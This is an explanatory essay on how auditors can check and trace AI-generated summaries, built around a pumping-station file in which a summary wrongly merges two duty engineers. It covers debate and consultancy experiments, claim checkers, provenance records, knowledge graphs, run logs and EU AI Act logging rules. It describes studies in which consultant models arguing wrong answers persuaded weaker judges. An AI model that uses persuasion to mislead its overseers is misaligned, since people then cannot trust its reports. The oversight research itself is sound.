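In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less picks one. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a long text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Over several rounds, each debater defended its answer and attacked the other, and could support its case with quotations that a program had verified. The judge was much like a manager who relies on a summary of a file they haven't read.

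Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024, including the one by Khan and colleagues. In these studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When people judged consultancies, many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. Real summaries are wrong less than half the time, so these comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of adding an opponent.

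Later work suggests that much of the benefit of debate comes from debaters quoting text the judge cannot see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that results are mixed when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not do the same for weaker models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped weak model judges in a test where they could see both the problem and the proposed answer. Neither study repeats the hidden-text experiment, so an auditor who wants to use a model as the judge should first test it on cases with known answers.

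In the pumping-station case, a debater who had to argue that two people were involved would search for evidence of a handover and quote the roster. The manager could then settle the question by reading two lines. But this works only if someone proposes that there were two people. If the models argue about whether the duty engineer lied, neither has to mention the handover. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking, whenever a summary attributes several actions to one title, whether the same person did them all.

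### What each kind of check costs

An auditor can check each claim separately, check the links between claims, or have someone else rebuild the conclusion from the file. To compare how long these take, suppose a model summarizes a 250-page file in 40 claims. Those claims form 780 pairs, but perhaps only 60 pairs are linked by a shared person, date or cause. The times below assume one minute per claim, two minutes per link and two minutes per page.

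| Check | Time for a person | What it catches in the duty-engineer case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 40 minutes | An invented alarm or a misquoted log entry | The merging of Okafor and Lindt |
| Links between claims | 2 hours | The merger, if the checker opens the roster, and an unsupported claim that the postponement caused the failure | Anything the summary leaves out, such as the corrosion |
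| Independent rebuilding | More than 8 hours | The merger and the omission, if the second reader notices them | Any misreading that both readers share |

The effort involved is very different for a model. If each claim needs a passage of 500 tokens, checking 40 claims means reading 20,000 tokens. Rebuilding the conclusion means reading the whole file, about 100,000 tokens, but a model can still do this in one request. It therefore makes sense to have a model rebuild the conclusion and a person examine any points where its version differs from the original.

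Sanayei and colleagues had Sauron check 2,586 requirements across 100 runs by a personal assistant for $298, or about 12 cents per requirement. Its F1 was 0.96. In a smaller test, removing the step that compares each claim with its source lowered the cost by 40% and F1 by 0.03. Checking every requirement in a separate session raised the cost by 63% without improving accuracy, so claims that rely on the same evidence are cheaper to check together.

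In some runs of the same tests, the researchers made the agent's claims contradict the final state of the user's data. Gandalf, a rival checker with access to both the agent's record and the data, flagged the sound versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones. Sauron's detection rate was 90 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Sauron's developers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that a checker needs to compare the two sources as well as have access to them.

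A second reader is most useful if it can't copy the first one's mistake. The auditor should withhold the first summary from the second reader and ask for a table of who held each post on each date before asking who did what. Using another company's model may also help, although models trained on similar text can make the same assumption about a job title. If the two readers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the auditor knows which passages to read. If they agree, the auditor should still check the roster before anyone loses a job.

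## What should a system record so that its conclusions can be traced?

An auditor who has only the false summary has to think of checking the roster. If the system had recorded whom it took "the duty engineer" to be in each document, the auditor could see the assumption at once, and a program could test the summary against the record. For the pumping-station file, the record needs to include a register of people, a table of events and a graph of causes.

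### Records for the pumping station

The register gives dates for each role, because a title identifies a person only at a particular time.

| Person | Role | From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | Duty engineer | Not stated | 4 March | Roster |
| Lindt | Duty engineer | 5 March | Not stated | Roster |

The event table records the words each document uses for a person next to the name the system inferred. It also gives the basis for each date, so a reader can check how the system worked out the date from a word like "yesterday".

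| Event | Person as written | Person inferred | Date | Basis of the date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed the inspection | Duty engineer | Okafor | 2 March | Date of the entry | Log |
| Acknowledged the alarm | Duty engineer | Lindt | 6 March | Date of the entry | Alarm log |
| Valve failed | – | – | 8 March | "Yesterday", counted from 9 March | Report |
| Denied knowing of the postponement | Duty engineer | Lindt, if the title means the holder on that day | 12 March | Date of the note | Interview note |

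Every link in the causal graph has to cite the words that support it. A link without supporting words goes on a list of open questions instead of in the graph.

| Proposed link | Supporting words | In the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| The postponement left the corrosion undiscovered | The report, on what the inspection would have shown | Yes |
| Nobody repaired the valve in time because the corrosion was undiscovered | None | No |
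| The unrepaired corrosion made the valve fail | The report mentions the corrosion together with the failure | Yes, marked as implied |
| The pressure problem behind the alarm damaged the valve | None | No |

A program can now check the summary, which attributes the postponement, the alarm entry and the denial to one person. For each event e, it looks up who that person could be:

C(e) = everyone in the register who held the stated title on the date of e

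The summary can be true only if somebody belongs to all three sets:

{Okafor} ∩ {Lindt} ∩ {Lindt} = ∅

The symbol ∩ gives the people who are in every set, and ∅ means there are none, so the summary fails. It would fail even if the auditor doubted who gave the interview, because nobody is in both the 2 March and 6 March sets.

The program also rejects the claim that the postponement caused the failure. It requires an unbroken path of links from one to the other, and this path has a gap at the missing repair.

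A person or a model first has to translate the summary into a form the program can check. The translation must keep the condition that the same person did all three things, or the false summary will pass, as it does with FActScore.

### Keeping people apart

Five recent systems keep at least part of such a record. Their developers measured the quality of the answers or the graphs, but none tested whether the record made it easier for a person to trace a conclusion or find a mistake.

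Many systems store what they read as a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are people, places or things, linked by the relations between them. They usually merge all mentions of a name into one node. A single "duty engineer" node would then connect to the postponement, the alarm and the denial, and so reproduce the false summary.

*Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving a person a separate node for each part of the text. The paper's example is Hermione Granger, who enforces the school rules early in the first Harry Potter book and helps break them later. Its system, E²RAG, extracts people and events separately, then links each person's node to the events in the same part whose descriptions mention that person's name. When a search finds a person, the system also retrieves the linked events.

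The researchers tested E²RAG on ChronoQA, a set of 497 questions about nine stories. Three language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. The best version of E²RAG averaged 7.13, and the best rival, LightRAG, averaged 6.88. However, that version also had a model draft a hypothetical answer to guide the search. Without the draft, E²RAG scored 6.71, below LightRAG and only slightly above ordinary retrieval at 6.60. The stories are famous, so the drafts may have drawn on plots from the model's training data, which wouldn't help with a private file.

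These scores measure only the quality of the answers. ChronoQA also gives the start and end positions of the passage that supports each answer, so researchers could test whether a system had found the right evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

Separate nodes prevent an automatic merger, but they don't establish who each person is. Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera (2025), in *LINK-KG*, therefore build a register. They work with American court cases about human smuggling, in which "the agent" may be a different officer at each checkpoint. The system works in three steps:

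1. A model lists the names and descriptions in each part of the text.
2. A model adds them to a register that links each description to a name. It can distinguish "the agent from Checkpoint A" from "the agent from Checkpoint B", and enters "null" if it can't tell whom a description means.
3. A model rewrites the text with the names filled in, and the system extracts a graph from the result.

Meher and colleagues tested LINK-KG on 16 cases. In the nine longer cases, 17.8% of its nodes duplicated another node, compared with 26.1% for an earlier system, CORE-KG, and 36.0% for GraphRAG, which doesn't resolve references. In the seven shorter cases, 10.6% of LINK-KG's nodes were duplicates. An expert reviewed the duplicates that a program had flagged and added any it had missed.

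The study measured how tidy the graphs were, not auditability or even the accuracy of the identities. A duplicate arises when a system splits one person into two. If LINK-KG wrongly merged Okafor and Lindt, the graph would have one fewer node and the duplicate count would not rise. The rewriting step could also mislead auditors, because "Lindt acknowledged the alarm" would look like a quotation from the alarm log. The system therefore has to keep the original wording beside the inserted name.

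### Writing down the causes

*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asks models whether a change would make an outcome more or less likely, without giving them a text to consult. A model builds a graph by proposing effects of the change, then effects of those effects, until it reaches the outcome. It then rates each link by whether the effect would change if the cause were absent or reversed. The system multiplies the ratings along a chain and drops the chain if the product is below 0.6. A chain of three links is therefore kept if each is rated 0.9, which gives 0.73, but dropped if each is rated 0.8, which gives 0.51.

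In tests by Lan and colleagues, this method raised the small model Mistral-7B's accuracy on 200 medical questions from 43.5%, which is worse than guessing, to 74.5%. The figures come from the best of several attempts, so a single run would probably score lower. They measured only accuracy and illustrated auditability with a case study. A reader can see which chain led to an answer, but its links cite no text, so the reader can check them only against other knowledge of the subject.

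*From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does extract the graph from documents. Its TCR-Agent records a date for each event and a reason for each causal link. If two events merely coincide or follow one another, both stay in the graph without a link, which would be right for the alarm and the valve failure. To answer a question about what would have happened otherwise, a program removes an event or cuts the links that lead from it. The model then compares the graph with the original text before it answers.

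With GPT-5.4, TCR-Agent correctly answered 70.4% of the questions in Yang and colleagues' own test. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with a plain prompt and 59.2% with the best competing method. The researchers measured accuracy but did not report whether the stated reasons matched the documents. A reason in the model's own words is weaker evidence than a quotation, because the model can write a plausible reason for a link that the text doesn't support.

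The same researchers also built TCR-Former, which moves the causal structure into the model's attention. On the small model Qwen-3-8B, it scored 75.7%, compared with 60.1% for TCR-Agent. Part of that gain comes from training, since a version of TCR-Agent with extra training scored 67.4%. TCR-Former is harder to audit, however, because it represents the events as internal numbers instead of a written graph, and an auditor would have no list of links to read.

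### Letting a program apply the changes

For facts that change, the record can be a list of changes that a program applies in order. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Jeonghoon Lee, 2026) tested this on documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. Three of ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning alone. Seven of the models were also tested extracting only the swaps, with a program working out the final rooms, and all seven solved all five documents. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median time fell from 136 to 10 seconds and the average cost by 55%.

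Lee also used swap problems from StateBench. On 30 problems with inputs of about 32,000 tokens, GPT-6 Sol solved none on its own, 27 when it could write and run code, and all 30 when it extracted the changes for Lee's program. Writing code therefore overcomes much of the difficulty that StateBench found, at least when the changes are easy to read.

The list of swaps should be useful to an auditor, who could compare any line with the document and recompute the result. Lee measured accuracy, time and cost but did not test this use. The room documents were also so regular that a simple pattern-matching program solved them without a language model.

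Ordinary prose was much harder. Lee trained a small model to read comments from software projects, such as one about moving a task to the next release, and name the new value of a field. The model was right on 68.8% of 500 freely worded comments, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that relied on how common each value was. It was right on 92% of 100 comments that stated the change explicitly. Emails about shift swaps can be as vague as the freely worded comments.

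### When the record itself is wrong

A table with names, dates and sources looks more reliable than a paragraph, even if a model filled it in by misreading the file. Suppose the model overlooks the second line of the roster and enters Okafor as duty engineer for all of March. The mechanical check then finds Okafor in all three sets and approves the false summary. Because the program worked correctly, the error is harder to suspect.

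A few extraction errors can make many results wrong when later entries depend on earlier ones. In one of Lee's tests, a small model misread event 278 in a series of 43,687, and the recorded state was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. Another small model misread only 2 of 5,000 room swaps, but they were in different documents, so two of the five final answers were wrong.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the text of 30% of the events in TCR-Agent's graphs with irrelevant text, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 57.2%. Without the step that compares the graph with the original document, it fell to 42.3%, below the 51.3% that the model scored without any graph. A record that replaces the original document can therefore be worse than no record, so every entry should point to the passage it came from.

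Published error rates for extraction vary with what researchers count. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 relations that a research system had extracted and found a problem with 2.4%. Most of these were connected to the evidence but not directly stated in it. One reversed the causation in the evidence by stating that misrepresentation in the media worsened legal barriers for transgender people. The system corrected this relation after retrieving more evidence.

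The 2.4% error rate doesn't count relations that the system failed to extract. Even at that rate, a chain of ten links would have only a 78% chance of being entirely right if the errors were independent.

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports a manual examination of 50 mistakes. The model had reversed relations, confused start dates with dates of birth or founding, and missed relations because the system had cut the text to 512 characters. In the pumping-station file, a cut like that could easily remove the roster line that names Lindt.

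Requiring a quotation for each entry catches invented evidence but not every misreading. *ConstructCIE* (2026) tested models on extracting causes from reports of construction accidents. For one small Llama model, changing the extraction strategy reduced invented evidence from 87.4% to 28.8% of errors. A larger share of the errors were then genuine passages that the model had wrongly chosen or only partly quoted. These percentages don't measure how often the model was wrong.

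A program can also look for conflicts within a graph, but most facts have nothing to conflict with. According to *Less but Sufficient* (2026), an outside consistency check can test a fact only if a second path in the graph connects the same two things, and few facts in the paper's experiment had one. For example, no document other than the pumping station's roster lists who was on duty, so a wrong entry in the register would cause no contradiction.

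Links to the source can expose errors in the source as well as in the extraction. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) describes an answer that gave a value from a research paper with a detailed citation. Following the citation revealed that the cited paper gave the value as 1.77 in one place and 1.78 in another. This is a single example, but the five larger studies lack this kind of evidence about traceability.

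### Keeping doubt visible

Letting entries stay unresolved can reduce false precision in a record. Lee's program gives each update one of three statuses. If the model's confidence is high, the program applies the model's reading as exact. If confidence is lower, the program either applies the reading with a warning or keeps several possible readings and works out the result for each.

The same idea works for identities and dates. Suppose the log had said only that the duty engineer postponed the inspection "in early March". The event table should give the range of possible dates, and the range covers the handover, so the set of possible people is {Okafor, Lindt}. The check then becomes

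{Okafor, Lindt} ∩ {Lindt} ∩ {Lindt} = {Lindt}

The summary could now be true, but it isn't proven. A program should report it as proven only if every set contains the same single person. If the program kept only the more likely name, the auditor would not learn that the file doesn't settle which name is correct.

The table should also give a range of possible dates for an undated event. If a note records only that someone warned the duty engineer "after the alarm", the table should give 6 March as the earliest possible date and leave the latest open. For a causal link, the system should record whether a document states it, a document implies it, or nobody has established it. When an auditor corrects an entry, the system should keep the old one and record the reason for the change.

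Leaving out a doubtful event is worse than marking it. In an early trial, Lee had the program silently skip changes that the model was unsure of, and the share of final states that were exactly right fell from 80.2% to at most 1.5%. In the pumping station's shift swaps, skipping an unclear email would produce a complete roster with two wrong names and no sign that anything had been skipped.

Too many warnings also make a record less useful, because an auditor who had to resolve every one would soon stop reading them. Lee replayed recorded readings that contained 24 errors. Keeping several candidates kept the program from ever presenting a wrong state as exact, but in long inputs between 74% and 99.7% of the states were not exact. In a test on dialogues, the program withheld 1,288 updates, 1,162 of which would have been right.

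The warnings also depend on the model's confidence, which can be misplaced. Lee later found a 25th error, which the program had applied without a warning because the model's confidence was high. A model that does not account for a possible change of duty engineer will also be confident. It is therefore safer to flag certain situations by rule, regardless of the model's confidence, such as when a title appears on both sides of a handover.

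### The record of the run

The register, events and causes describe the file. An investigator who wants to find out why a particular summary went wrong also needs a record of what the system did. The table lists what to keep and what each item could reveal about the false summary.

| Item | What to keep | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | An exact copy of every version used | Whether someone corrected the roster afterwards |
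| Retrieval | The search query, the ranked passages and which of them the model received | Whether the roster reached the model |
| Omissions | Files that failed to open and text that the system cut | Whether the roster's second line was missing |
| Prompts | The question, standing instructions and earlier messages | Whether the question implied that one person did everything |
| Model | The exact version and its settings | Whether the provider has since changed the model |
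| Notes | Every version of the extracted tables, notes and summaries | When "Okafor" became "the duty engineer" |
| Tool calls | What the system sent to each tool and what came back | What a web page or database contained that day |
| Review | Each draft, with the name of the person who changed or approved it | Whether the approved draft is the one in use |

Systems often keep the passages that a search selected and discard the rest of the ranking. The discarded part matters more for explaining the duty-engineer error. If the search ranked the roster eleventh and sent only the top ten passages to the model, the model could not have taken the handover into account. If the roster was in the model's input, the error arose later, in reading or reasoning.

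A file name isn't enough to identify a document, because someone may replace the contents and keep the name. With each copy, the system can also store a hash, which is a short code calculated from the contents. If anyone alters even one character, the hash will almost certainly change. A matching hash therefore shows that the investigator has the same document the model had, though not that what the document says is true.

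Even a full run record doesn't show what happened inside the model. It may show that the roster reached the model and that the next note called both engineers "the duty engineer". An auditor would still need the tests with altered files to investigate whether the model overlooked the second line or misunderstood it.

### What a rerun can reproduce

With such a record, an investigator can replay the parts of the job that ordinary programs did. Lee's program uses only whole numbers and a lookup table, so the same list of swaps always gives the same final rooms. Anyone can also repeat the check on the duty engineer and confirm that the false summary fails, provided the stored register and events are intact.

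Rerunning the model on the file is less reliable, because models usually generate each word partly at random. A developer can set a model to output the most likely word every time, but small differences in calculation between machines can still affect the result.

Lee measured such differences for a small model with inspectable internal workings. A separate component, the selector, scored the possible readings of each event, and the gap between its two highest scores indicated its confidence. When the same inputs ran on two machines, that gap changed by as much as 46.9. Of 299 long inputs, 5 contained a correct reading with a gap smaller than that under one version of the selector, and 175 did under another. Those readings could in principle come out differently on another machine, although both versions had read every event correctly in the original test.

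A customer of a commercial model has less control because the provider chooses the machines and may withdraw the version that wrote the summary. A new web search may also return different pages. Outsiders can use Lee's release to rescore the recorded runs, but they can't repeat the part of the reading done by the trained selectors, because the release leaves them out.

A rerun is still useful for estimating how often an error occurs, but only the stored notes can establish where the original error entered. Suppose a model merges the two engineers in one run out of ten. A single rerun has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, and an auditor who sees it might wrongly conclude that the original error came from somewhere else. With 20 reruns, the chance of seeing the error at least once is 88%.

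### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records for systems it classes as high-risk. That class covers stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and migration, and AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. A tool for evaluating staff would probably count as an employment use, but a general tool for summarising documents might not, even if a manager used it to decide whom to blame for the valve.

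The logging duties are in three articles:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its use.
- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text.
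- **Article 26** covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system's operation and to keep the logs under their control, again for at least six months.

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

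None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also clarifies a grace period in the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

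Once the duties apply, the logs could still contain too little information for this kind of audit. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the law states what the logs are for but doesn't explicitly require them to include retrieved passages, intermediate notes or the evidence for each claim.

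appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* translates Article 12 into engineering practice. It recommends logging each use of the model, identifying the versions of the data, and giving each run an identifier so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced the model. Such logs might show that the pumping station's system received five documents on 13 March and returned the false summary. They would not necessarily show which engineer the system had in mind for each entry.

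One could read Article 12 more strictly, because it calls for a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. For a system that draws conclusions about people from case files, that could reasonably include recording the passages behind each conclusion. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions don't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which those logs don't capture. The wording of Article 12 doesn't settle whether this interpretation is correct.

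The minimum period may also be too short. If the manager received the summary in mid-March and dismissed Lindt because of it, the logs could be gone by mid-September, before a tribunal heard the case. Each company's duty also covers only the logs it controls. The provider might hold the prompts and retrieved passages while the pumping station holds the documents, and an investigator would need both. An organisation that expects to defend such decisions should agree with its provider in advance on what to log, how long to keep it and who can see it.
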